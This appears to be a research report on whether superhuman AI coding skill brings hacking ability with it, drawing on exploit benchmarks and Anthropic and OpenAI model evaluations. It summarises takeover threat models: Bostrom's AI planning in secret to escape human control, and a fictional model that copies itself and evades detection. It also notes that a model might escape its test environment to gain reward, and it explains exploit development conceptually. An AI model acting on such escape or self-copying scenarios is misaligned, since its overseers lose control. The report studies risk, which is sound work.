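# Capabilities that arrive bundled with superhuman coding skill

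## The claim and the terms it uses

AI companies are trying to automate AI research, so that AI systems write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Some forecasters expect AI to become superhuman at this work while it is still weak at other skills that give it power, such as breaking into computers, persuading people or running factories. This report calls this combination an AI-research-first profile.

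A company whose AI was a superhuman researcher and little else would have time to use it for safety research, tighten its own security and brief governments before the next dangerous capability arrived. The gap is the time between AI reaching superhuman research skill and AI reaching some other dangerous capability. Each of these other capabilities has its own gap, which is negative if the capability arrives before superhuman research skill.

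One objection to this picture starts from the fact that much of AI research is software work. An AI that is superhuman at research will therefore presumably have superhuman coding skill too, meaning that it does the software work of the best human engineers, faster and more cheaply. That much skill may bring with it the ability to hack, to operate computers unsupervised and perhaps to control physical infrastructure. Each of these would then be a bundled capability, an ability that appears as an unintended by-product of training for another.

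### From research skill to the other powers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave research skill a special place in *Superintelligence* (2014). The book's sixth chapter names six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. A reading-group guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, pairs each with its uses:

- intelligence amplification: making itself more intelligent
- strategizing: reaching distant goals against opposition
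- social manipulation: winning support and getting free of human control
- hacking: taking over hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research: creating weapons, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity: earning the money to pay for the rest

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI could be a dangerous hacker long before it met that standard.

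Intelligence amplification differs from the other five superpowers because the AI applies it to itself. A system that is good enough at AI programming can build any skill it lacks. Bostrom calls this "indirect reach", meaning that such a system "can develop new cognitive modules and skills as needed". For example, an AI with no social skill could use its research skill to acquire some. The order of events in Bostrom's takeover scenario follows from this. At first, human programmers do most of the work of improving the AI. Then the AI does most of it, and perhaps acquires whatever superpowers it still lacks. It plans in secret and acts only after that.

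On this account, the gap lasts until the AI has built the other abilities. Bostrom models the speed of improvement as dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, O is the effort going into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If O rises in proportion to I while R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially and the other abilities could follow quickly. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, pointed out that R may also rise in proportion to I, in which case intelligence grows only linearly and there is no explosion. Benthall saw two reasons to expect R to rise. A system may use up the easy improvements first, and better prediction needs new data from the world, which self-modification cannot supply.

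Bundling does not depend on which side of that dispute is right. If training for research has already made an AI a good hacker, the AI doesn't have to develop that skill later, so the developer gets no extra time even if self-improvement is slow.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) states the bundling claim. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains its models above all to speed up its own research. Its model Agent-1 is good at many things and "great at helping with AI research". The training environments (simulated workplaces with tasks to practise on) that teach it "to autonomously code and web-browse also make it a good hacker". In the same passage, Agent-1 can also help terrorists design bioweapons. This ability comes from its expert knowledge of every field and its web searches rather than from coding.

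The scenario then describes what looks like a negative gap. By January 2027 its next model, Agent-2, is almost as good as the best humans at research engineering, which means designing and running experiments. Its "research taste", or judgement of what to study, only matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of the company's staff. Agent-2 is not yet a superhuman researcher, but it could already hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. The scenario is not evidence that events will go this way, but it shows that people can expect early automation of AI research without expecting a quiet period afterwards.

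### Four meanings of "bundled"

The sentence about Agent-1 reads like a single claim. "Bundled" can stand for at least four, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The weakest version of the claim is a correlation, in which models that score higher on coding tests also score higher on hacking tests. Anyone with both scores for enough models can check it. But language models improve at almost everything with time and computing power, so a high correlation may mean only that newer models are better overall.

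A claim of common cause is the stronger claim that one underlying skill produces both scores, such as working out what a program will do with an input its writer never expected. Benthall's remark that hacking and social manipulation are both partly matters of prediction is one such claim. It also shows the danger of choosing too general a cause, since prediction would bundle nearly every ability with every other. To test for a common cause, researchers would have to weaken or strengthen the suspected skill in a model and see whether both abilities change. Failing that, they could compare models of equal general ability that differ in coding.

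Sufficiency is the claim that training for coding is enough, by itself, to produce hacking ability. Testing this claim requires knowing what the training included, and accounts of Claude Mythos Preview disagree about that. The AI company Anthropic held that model back from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. According to a newsletter article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train it on security tasks, and its skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an essay that claims no inside information, says that Anthropic probably trained the model directly on attacks through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to success.

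The essay's case is circumstantial. A computer can easily check whether an attack worked, practice targets are plentiful, and Anthropic already had the simulated machines. The model's gains were largest in hacking, smaller in coding and smaller still in most other areas, which suggests targeted training. The newsletter's version deserves more weight because Anthropic, unlike the essayist, knows what it trained the model on. But in both versions, coding skill is necessary. A model that never succeeds at an attack can't learn from its successes, and under the essay's theory, Mythos began to succeed because it was skilled at software engineering.

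Unplanned abilities also appear outside security. Anthropic reports that Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, though it had not explicitly trained them for this task. This ability is a by-product, but the result doesn't show that it came from coding practice.

The last meaning is that research skill and hacking skill reach dangerous levels at about the same time. Of the four meanings, only this one directly changes the gap, and the other three do not imply it. Suppose that successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a research test and always half as much on a hacking test, so the scores are perfectly correlated. If research becomes superhuman at 60 and hacking becomes dangerous at 30, both arrive in the same model. If hacking instead becomes dangerous at 40, it arrives one model later, and if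 at 20, one model earlier. Evidence about timing therefore requires two thresholds, preferably fixed in advance, and the date each was crossed.

The timing claim can also be true when the sufficiency claim is false. If *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* is right about the training, other developers can add the same hacking practice without much computing power. The essay predicts that existing open-source models will reach similar levels this way within a year. Hacking skill would then arrive early because developers chose to train it.

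Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, offers an example of how correlation turns into a date. Dean's measure is a variant of the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. (A model with a ten-hour horizon may itself finish in minutes.) For Dean's "hacking horizon" the clock runs for a team of five top professionals. Past the range of existing tests, Dean assumed that hacking ability is highly correlated with the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, and extrapolated the one from the other. These are some of the resulting figures for the leading company's best internal model:

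| Date | Speed-up of AI research | Hacking horizon |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 times | 5 hours |
| April 2027 | 5 times | 24 hours |
| August 2027 | 25 times | 400 hours |
| December 2027 | 1,000 times | 200,000 hours |

The later figures cannot diverge, because Dean tied them together, but they do not determine when hacking becomes dangerous. Dean took that threshold from a poll of ten participants in a security workshop. Their answers implied that an AI would need a horizon of roughly 3,000 hours to seize control of computers in its own well-defended data centre, a level that the forecast reaches around October 2027. Different answers would have moved the date without changing the correlation.

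### The vocabulary of computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that could let someone do something they are not authorised to do. For example, a website might let visitors download files from one folder by typing in file names, but never check those names. The missing check is a vulnerability. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to cause unauthorised behaviour. In this case, it could be a file name that points outside the folder and fetches the site's passwords. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people who could fix it do not know about, so no fix is available when an attack comes.

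Finding a flaw is often much easier than exploiting it. A single flaw in well-defended software may yield only what security researchers call a primitive, a small ability the software is meant to prevent, such as reading one stretch of memory. An attacker may have to combine several. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* when explaining Anthropic's caution over Mythos Preview. The model could find complex vulnerabilities, but they were most concerned by its ability to turn vulnerabilities into primitives and combine those into complete attacks.

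Tests of hacking differ in how much of an attack they cover. In a capture-the-flag task, the player breaks into a prepared target and retrieves a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the player can attempt a multi-step attack, moving from machine to machine. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. It began with questions in a chat window, but the models kept improving, so it moved on to capture-the-flag tasks and then built simulated multi-step attacks.

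High scores on puzzles overstate what a model can do to a real target. Organisers choose puzzles that somebody can solve and define success clearly, while a real attacker may spend days on an approach that fails. Dean allowed for this in *Security Forecast* by converting a perfect score on puzzles that took the fastest human team up to 25 hours into a hacking horizon of only five hours.

### What a model can do and what its public version will do

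Safeguards are refusals, filters and access limits that restrict what a model will do without removing its capabilities, which makes evidence about bundling easy to misread. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable 5 and, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 uses separate AI systems, called classifiers, to detect requests about hacking and some other subjects and pass them to an older, weaker model. When Anthropic set the classifiers to block such requests outright and ran its hacking tests, Fable 5 made no progress, although the tests included no attempts to get around the safeguards.

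A tester with access only to Fable 5 would have seen it program superbly but fail to hack, and might have concluded that a model can have the first skill without the second. But the failure to hack would have reflected the classifiers rather than the model's ability, so the informative results about bundling come from versions without safeguards.

A model's capability and its availability can also change at different times. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic went from judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model to selling a public version in less than three months. That interval reflects how fast the company built filters, and the model had its hacking skill throughout. Whether capability or availability matters depends on the danger. Availability determines what an ordinary customer can do with a model, while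 capability determines what a thief could do with a stolen copy, since classifiers are separate systems that the thief can leave behind. Capability also determines what the model could do if it acted against its developer. Whether it would do so is a separate question, and the fictional safety team in the Agent-2 episode has tested only what the model can do.

### Coding agents in late 2026

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and corrects code through tools over many steps, and the best ones now finish some jobs that would take human engineers weeks or months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 453*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines in a test without seeing its source code; the test's makers guessed that an unaided engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. In early trials of Fable 5, the payments company Stripe reported that the model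 took a day to make a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the successor on sale in late November, describes an agent that works for days on loosely defined engineering problems and directs hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. It also runs machine-learning experiments and checks what each change contributed, which is much of the daily work of AI research. On FrontierCode 2.0, a test of difficult programming tasks, it scores 49.1%, up from 32.4% for the previous version. Coding agents are thus superhuman at large jobs with a clear test of success, but not yet at all software work. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt thinks that the checkable jobs may be enough to speed up AI research substantially, because an agent that can test its own output recovers from its mistakes.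 Clark reported that in April 2026 Greenblatt doubled his estimate of the probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from 15% to 30%.

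## Why skill at writing software carries over to attacking it

The ability to test its own output helps a coding agent find security flaws as well as write programs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's security researchers used the model. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and started Claude Code, the company's ordinary coding agent, with a short request to find a vulnerability. The model typically read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. When the result was unclear, it added code to reveal what was happening or used a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and displays its memory. It then reported either that there was no flaw or how to reproduce the one it had found.

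An engineer fixing a bug works in much the same way, but finishes with a repair. The two jobs share at least six skills:

| Skill | Writing and repairing software | Attacking software |
|---|---|---|
| Reading unfamiliar code | Finding the right place for a change in someone else's program | Finding the places where the program handles data from outsiders |
| Predicting program state | Working out which values the program may meet, so that it handles them all | Working out which input leads to a state that the author thought impossible |
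| Debugging | Tracing a failure to its cause in order to remove it | Tracing a crash to its cause in order to see what else it allows |
| Building test inputs | Covering normal use and unusual cases | Triggering a flaw, then controlling its effect |
| Using tools | Debuggers, test suites and the command line | The same tools, plus others for scanning networks and reading programs without their source code |
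| Persisting through failed attempts | Revising a repair until the tests pass | Revising an attack, often without knowing whether any attack can work |

Much of the code reading involved in finding bugs requires no experience with attacks. Before a search, Anthropic's researchers had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles logins or processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. An experienced engineer who had never attacked software could probably produce a similar ranking.

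Predicting program state matters most where random testing fails. Security researchers often test software by fuzzing, or feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. FFmpeg numbers the pieces of each video frame and reserves one number to mean that no piece is there. If a frame has enough pieces, the count reaches the reserved number, and the program then treats empty space as part of the picture. Real videos use only a handful of pieces per frame, so ordinary use never exposes the flaw. But someone reading the code can find it by asking what happens when the count reaches the reserved number, which a careful engineer would ask just to make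 sure the program is correct.

A model that is weak in the shared skills also tends to be a weak hacker. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a model built for writing and reasoning about code. The model beats other open models of its size on software engineering tests, but it completed only one of twelve exploit-writing tasks, and three other open models completed one or two each. According to Meta, the models failed mainly because they lost track of attacks with many steps, guessed when they should have used a debugger, and could not invent techniques beyond the well-documented ones. The first two weaknesses would also hold back a programmer, so training that fixes them to improve coding should also improve hacking. Inventing new attack techniques has no obvious equivalent in everyday programming.

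### What programming practice leaves out

Hacking a real organisation also requires avoiding detection, whereas engineers usually want a record of everything they do. Trial and error works well for a coding agent, but an attacker's failed attempts can set off alarms. Meta gave each model ten attempts at every task, with no defenders present. It acknowledges that monitoring software, barriers between machines and the defenders' response would all affect whether a real attack succeeded.

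Attackers need knowledge of their targets too, such as which software an organisation runs, how it sets up its accounts and which machines hold anything valuable. They have to gather much of this during the attack. They also draw on general security knowledge, which specialising in code doesn't guarantee. On a multiple-choice test of this knowledge, Meta's coding model scored 63.6%, while its general-purpose model Llama 4 Maverick scored 70.5%.

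An attacker must also judge when to act, because some mistakes cannot be undone. A programmer whose change breaks something can usually restore the previous version, but if an exploit crashes its target instead of taking control, the owner may investigate, find the flaw and fix it. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one attempt, which makes reliability valuable. In one of their examples, Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable exploit for a flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Publicly known exploits for the same flaw depended partly on chance. Seunghyun Lee, one of the test's creators, had once discussed the plan Mythos Preview used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

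That exploit took considerable engineering skill, but the test did not require the model to judge whether an attack was worth the risk. Some programming does require this kind of judgement, for example when an agent works directly on a company's live database. But most programming tasks with automatic tests give little practice in it.

### A missing length check

The buffer overflow, a textbook flaw, illustrates how much an engineer's work and an attacker's can overlap. Suppose a program asks visitors for their name and sets aside 64 bytes of memory to hold it. The program copies in whatever the visitor types without checking the length. A name longer than 64 bytes overwrites whatever is stored next to that space.

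The engineer and the attacker start with the same reasoning. Both notice the copying instruction, check whether earlier code limits the name's length, and trace the name back to the visitor, who can make it any length. They predict that an overlong name will overwrite other data, so they type one in, and the program crashes. Both then use a debugger to confirm that the long name caused the crash.

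After that, the engineer and the attacker have different goals. The engineer needs a check that rejects every overlong name and still accepts every valid one. The engineer then keeps the overlong name as a permanent test and looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the program. It hardly matters what the overwritten data was for, because visitors can no longer reach it.

It matters a great deal to the attacker. A crash may be enough to take a service down, but taking control requires overwriting something useful, such as a record of what the visitor is allowed to do. The attacker has to learn what lies beyond the 64 bytes, whether changing it would help and what to put there. Modern computers make this harder by placing data at unpredictable locations and running risky programs in a sandbox, a walled-off area with few permissions. The attacker may need a second flaw to find the data and a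 third to escape from the sandbox. But the attacker needs only one input that works, while the engineer's check has to handle every possible input.

An engineer's fix can even save an attacker the work of finding the bug. When a software company publishes a patch, anyone can compare the new version with the old one, and an added length check shows where one was missing. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call the patch a "roadmap to the bug". Attackers can use it to target every machine whose owner has not yet installed the patch.

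Carlini and colleagues report a missing check that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When another computer acknowledged receiving a range of data, OpenBSD checked that the end of the range was plausible but did not check the start. This was usually harmless. Mythos Preview then found a second mistake, which would crash the machine only if a number were below one limit and above another at the same time, which seemed impossible. But OpenBSD's method of comparing numbers gave wrong answers when they were extremely far apart, and the missing check let an outsider supply such a number. An engineer tracing an unexplained crash would need the same chain of reasoning. The thousand runs that led to this flaw cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings.

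Mythos Preview's clearest gains were in developing exploits, the part of the work that ordinary bug-fixing doesn't require. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, concludes that the model was clearly a large advance in this area. It is less sure about the model's advance in finding flaws, which earlier models already did very well. It cites a claim by the security company AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, however, so this is weak evidence about how those models would do in a full search.

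### One training method for both jobs

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts, and both writing software and attacking it provide one. A developer can teach a model to code by giving it a faulty program and rewarding it when its repair passes a set of tests. The same setup can teach hacking if the developer instead rewards the model for crashing the target.

Crashes are a good signal because a computer can check whether a memory error is real. Carlini and colleagues used a standard tool for detecting such errors, and when they sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that an earlier model had found, all were real. But a reward based on crashes covers only finding a flaw. To reward a complete exploit, the model's developer can use a capture-the-flag task.

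A weak model may never produce a working exploit, but rewards for partial progress would help it learn. Cheng and colleagues describe ExploitBench, a test that divides exploit development into 16 abilities and uses a program to check each one. For the easier abilities, the program runs the attack on both the flawed and repaired versions of the software, so a crash with some other cause doesn't count. For the harder ones, it repeats the attack with the memory arranged differently, so a lucky guess fails. ExploitBench is meant to measure models, but a developer could use the same kind of check to train them.

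The choice of reward affects which skills carry over. In the length-check example, a reward for a working repair strengthens the habits of tracing the name to its source, predicting the overflow and reproducing the crash. An attacker needs all of these, so coding practice should improve this part of hacking without anyone intending it. The same reward does not train the model to recognise what the neighbouring data controls, so it would have to work that out from general knowledge of computers or learn it from practice at exploitation.

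Neither reward trains a model to be stealthy or cautious if every attempt runs on a disposable copy of the target, where even a hundred noisy failures bring no penalty. A developer who wanted a stealthy model could subtract points whenever an attempt set off an alarm.

### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

Carlini and colleagues wrote on 7 April 2026 that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack. They called its hacking abilities "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and said the same improvements that made the model better at fixing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing, the programme that gave the model to selected defenders, also attributed the model's hacking ability to its skill in coding and reasoning.

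The word "explicitly" rules out only a deliberate effort to teach hacking. A model can still practise attacks that nobody planned. For instance, if breaking out of its test environment is the quickest way to a reward, reinforcement learning will strengthen whatever made the escape possible.

Four days later Beren Millidge, who works on training language models, published the rival explanation in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*. Millidge suspects that the model practiced attacks directly during training. Making a model larger, Millidge argues, brings broad but modest gains, while a sudden leap in one skill usually comes from training environments built for that skill. Models' gains in mathematics and programming contests followed this pattern in 2025. Millidge thinks that models have a great deal of unused capacity, but that good environments and worked examples to start from are scarce. Anthropic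 could have turned its regular safety tests of hacking ability into practice tasks.

A sudden leap in a model's success at exploits is weaker evidence of special practice than it looks. If an exploit takes ten steps and failing at any one of them ruins it, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes about 3% of its exploits (0.7 to the tenth power), while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 60%. Improving reliability at each step by roughly a third multiplies the overall success rate by about twenty. Real exploits are messier, because the steps differ in difficulty and the model can retry some of them. But general gains in reliability could still turn a model that almost never completes an exploit into one that often does, without special practice.

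Results from small open models raise doubt about whether coding practice improves hacking at all. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 323 capture-the-flag tasks, from high-school to professional level. SWE-agent-LM, a model trained as a coding agent, solved 12.7% of the tasks at 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Qwen2.5-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size, solved 23.2%. At 7 billion parameters, the coding agent solved none and the general model solved 10.8%.

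Zhuo and colleagues then trained the models on security examples produced without running any real targets. They collected 6,188 written solutions to old puzzles and had one language model play a hacker while another played the computer. The second model could see the solution and gave small hints when the first got stuck. The researchers kept only the sessions that ended with the right answer and trained each model on 9,464 of them. The larger coding agent rose from 12.7% to 26.3%, close to the general model, which rose from 23.2% to 27.9%. The smaller coding agent rose from 0% to 16.7%, also close to its general counterpart.

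These results count against automatic transfer, but they don't show that coding practice is useless for hacking. The smaller coding agent solved none of the high-school puzzles, while the general model solved about a third. This suggests that narrow training had made the agent bad at unfamiliar kinds of task, regardless of what it understood about programs. The comparison is also flawed because SWE-agent-LM was built on a different version of Qwen2.5 from the one Zhuo and colleagues compared it with. And all these models were far weaker than Mythos Preview. Even if coding skill didn't carry over to hacking in these models, it may do so in a model that has much more of it.

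The same team's next project supports Millidge's point about environments. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled 658 puzzles that run on real software. Setting one up can take an expert an hour, but their automatic system took half a second on average. They had two existing models, including the coding model Qwen3-Coder, attempt the puzzles and selected 486 successful attempts as training examples. Training on these raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 9.9 percentage points, to 31.9%. Cyber-Zero had brought the same model to 33.4% with nearly twenty times as many examples. Since a few hundred examples improved the score this much, the model probably already had most of the necessary skills and needed to learn how to apply them. The practice and test puzzles were similar, though, so the gain may be smaller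 against real targets.

### A strong coder without the security practice

To tell these accounts apart, a developer would need a model that matches Mythos at coding but has never practised attacks. If general improvements explain Mythos's hacking skill, this model should hack about as well as Mythos. If Millidge is right, it should be much worse at hacking. If the pattern in the small models holds at larger scale, it should hack no better than earlier models that were worse at coding.

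Anthropic came close to making this comparison in July 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a model that had no specific training in security tasks and is comparable at AI research to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Opus 5 also matches or beats Mythos 5 on many other tests. Anthropic had deliberately withheld security training from both Opus 5 and the previous Opus model, Claude Opus 4.8.

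Quartz (2026) reported that in a test on open-source programs, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, close to Mythos 5's 80%. But Opus 5 produced only 4 working exploits, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. These counts are small, but the system card also describes Opus 5 as substantially behind at exploitation. Opus 5 still outperformed Opus 4.8 at security tasks overall.

Hacking skill therefore rose along with general ability even though Anthropic withheld practice at hacking, which is strong evidence that some skill carries over. As the length-check example would suggest, Opus 5 is almost level with Mythos 5 at research, which relies on reasoning that engineers and attackers share. It is well behind at writing exploits, the more dangerous half of hacking, which relies on reasoning that only attackers need.

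The reason Opus 5 lags at exploitation is less clear. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says it created the gap deliberately by avoiding offensive training. That fits Millidge's theory, but the two models differ in other ways. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes the gap only partly to the missing training and describes Mythos-level models as bigger. If exploits depend on long chains of difficult steps, a larger model might have an advantage that doesn't show up in ordinary coding tests.

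Anthropic's two statements are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 places that model only modestly above Mythos Preview at tasks such as exploit development, so Mythos Preview was already nearly as good, supposedly without explicit training in those tasks. If that is right, withholding such training can't be the whole reason Opus 5 is so far behind, and size or some other general difference must account for much of the gap. If the missing training does explain the gap, Mythos Preview probably had more practice at attacks, planned or unplanned, than the April statement suggests. A decisive test would give two copies of one model the same coding practice and give only one copy practice at attacks. A stricter version would also use data filtering, removing material about attacks from the training data so that the other copy could not learn the techniques by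 reading about them.

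## What coding-capable models have done in offensive cyber tests

Whatever the source of Mythos Preview's skill, testers can measure how far it and other models get in an attack. A typical attack on an organisation has three stages: finding a flaw, building an exploit for it, and moving from the first captured machine to more important ones. Models became good at finding flaws, which is the stage closest to ordinary debugging, before they became good at exploiting them. They first broke through a well-defended test network only in late 2026.

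### Finding flaws

No public test is a good measure of how well models find software flaws. CyberGym, which covers 1,507 old vulnerabilities, comes close, but testers describe each flaw to the model and count how often it can make the program crash. Mythos Preview already scores near the maximum on CyberGym. For its June 2026 review, Epoch AI therefore looked at what happened when companies got access to the model through Project Glasswing.

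The software industry keeps a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, graded by severity. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity entries from 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April, the month Glasswing began, and 262% above it in May. The true rise is probably larger, because vulnerabilities can take time to reach the catalogue.

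One participant, the Firefox developer Mozilla, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new kinds of vulnerability. Another, the security company Palo Alto Networks, said that Mythos Preview and other leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks on a company's own systems) in less than three weeks.

But the number of flaws found depends on how much searching people pay for as well as on which model does it. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for more than 5,000 searches like the one that found the OpenBSD flaw. An older model with the same budget might also have produced a surge in reports. The catalogue doesn't record what each search cost, so we can't use it to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the budget.

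Curl, a code library that programs use to transfer data over the internet, is a harder test because the easy flaws were already gone. It is one of the most heavily audited pieces of software, and its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Glasswing. Mythos Preview found one real vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did noticeably better than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good. Another possibility is that curl had few flaws left, so even a much better tool would have found little.

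Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantages at this stage were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of how serious a flaw is. Its skill at exploitation probably contributed to both, since a model that can build an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real and how much damage it allows. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found that the model could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack, and this helped them decide which minor bugs to fix.

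### Building exploits

Many security tests count a crash as success. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, set out to measure the work that comes after it.

Their test uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixes it, so it doesn't have to find anything. It then has 300 turns, each made up of some reasoning and one use of a tool, to climb a ladder of 16 abilities in five tiers:

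| Tier | Abilities | What the model has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (lowest) | 2 | Make the program run the faulty code |
| 4 | 3 | Trigger the flaw, so that the faulty version misbehaves and the repaired one does not |
| 3 | 4 | Read and change memory inside V8's sandbox |
| 2 | 5 | Read and change memory outside the sandbox, and work out where the program has put its data |
| 1 (highest) | 2 | Take control of what the program does next, and finally run any code at all |

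V8's normal defences stay on throughout. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws, even though the patches are public, which suggests how hard the top tier is for people.

In May 2026, the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested could usually reach the faulty code and often crash the program, but they almost never got past the sandbox. Only GPT-5.5 escaped it, on one flaw, and it ran its own code there only when it worked inside OpenAI's coding tool. Mythos Preview reached the test's highest level on 18 of the 41 flaws. Cheng and colleagues put the total at 21 after adding a second set of runs, in which the testers' software reminded the model to use up its turns or to finish in time. A test that ended at crashing the program would have missed most of the difference between Mythos Preview and the public models.

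The public models' results also depended heavily on the type of flaw. They made some progress on flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a browser, but none on flaws in the compiler that speeds up a web page's code while the page is running. Exploiting those compiler flaws requires working out how successive rounds of optimisation change a program and when each round happens. The type of flaw hardly mattered for Mythos Preview. Following a compiler's transformations is demanding software engineering in its own right, so general coding skill ought to help. The pattern fits Anthropic's account of the model's training, though practice at attacks could also have produced it.

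GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the benchmark could no longer measure further improvement. Gooding reported the score in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also tested the model on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and it scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch.

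The drop from 100% to 39% has at least two possible explanations. Descriptions of the older flaws, and working exploits for some of them, have been online for up to two years, so a model may have been trained on them. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, because Google keeps strengthening V8. The significance of the 39% depends on how the test was scored. If it is the share of flaws that the model fully exploited, GPT-6 Astra can take over a current browser engine through roughly two in five recent bugs. If it is the share of the 16 abilities, a model that only crashed every target would score 31%.

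*ExploitGym* (2026) is a broader test, with 898 real vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel (the core of Linux) and many ordinary programs. For each vulnerability, the model gets a description and an input that triggers it. In the standard setting, the model has two hours, and the testers switch off several defences. To succeed, it must run unauthorised code on the target and use that code to retrieve a secret string. A second model then judges whether the first model used the assigned vulnerability.

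Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. Mythos Preview also retrieved the string in 69 other attempts by a route that didn't count, such as exploiting a different flaw. These routes would have worked just as well in a real attack. They show how a model good at both finding and exploiting flaws can get around an obstacle.

GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. The maximum possible score is below 100%, because many of the test's 898 flaws are not serious enough to let an attacker run code. The test's makers told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% of the flaws are probably serious enough. If OpenAI used the standard settings, GPT-6 Astra exploited about two thirds of the exploitable flaws. On the same assumption, Mythos Preview exploited about a quarter of them in the spring.

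Memorised exploits can't explain every result. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out automatically. Real attackers had stolen from all 12, but reports of the thefts appeared only after the models' training data ended. The models had to find the flaw themselves and then steal the money in a simulation. With eight tries at each contract, Mythos Preview stole from all 12, taking a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. But smart contracts are far smaller than browsers, so their flaws are easier to find.

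### Flaws that nobody has planted

The security-testing company Irregular combines finding and exploiting in FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and devices. The model gets a goal that a computer can check, but no description of a flaw, and Irregular has not planted one. Some challenges can be solved with a known vulnerability, while others require a zero-day. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty:

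| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

One of the zero-days GPT-6 Astra found was in the latest version of a widely used open-source database. The model's exploit let an attacker with network access to the database run commands on the server. Another zero-day was in a browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

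GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on all three lower levels. Experts' expectations of difficulty therefore don't reliably predict how models perform, except at the Elite level, where both models failed completely. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

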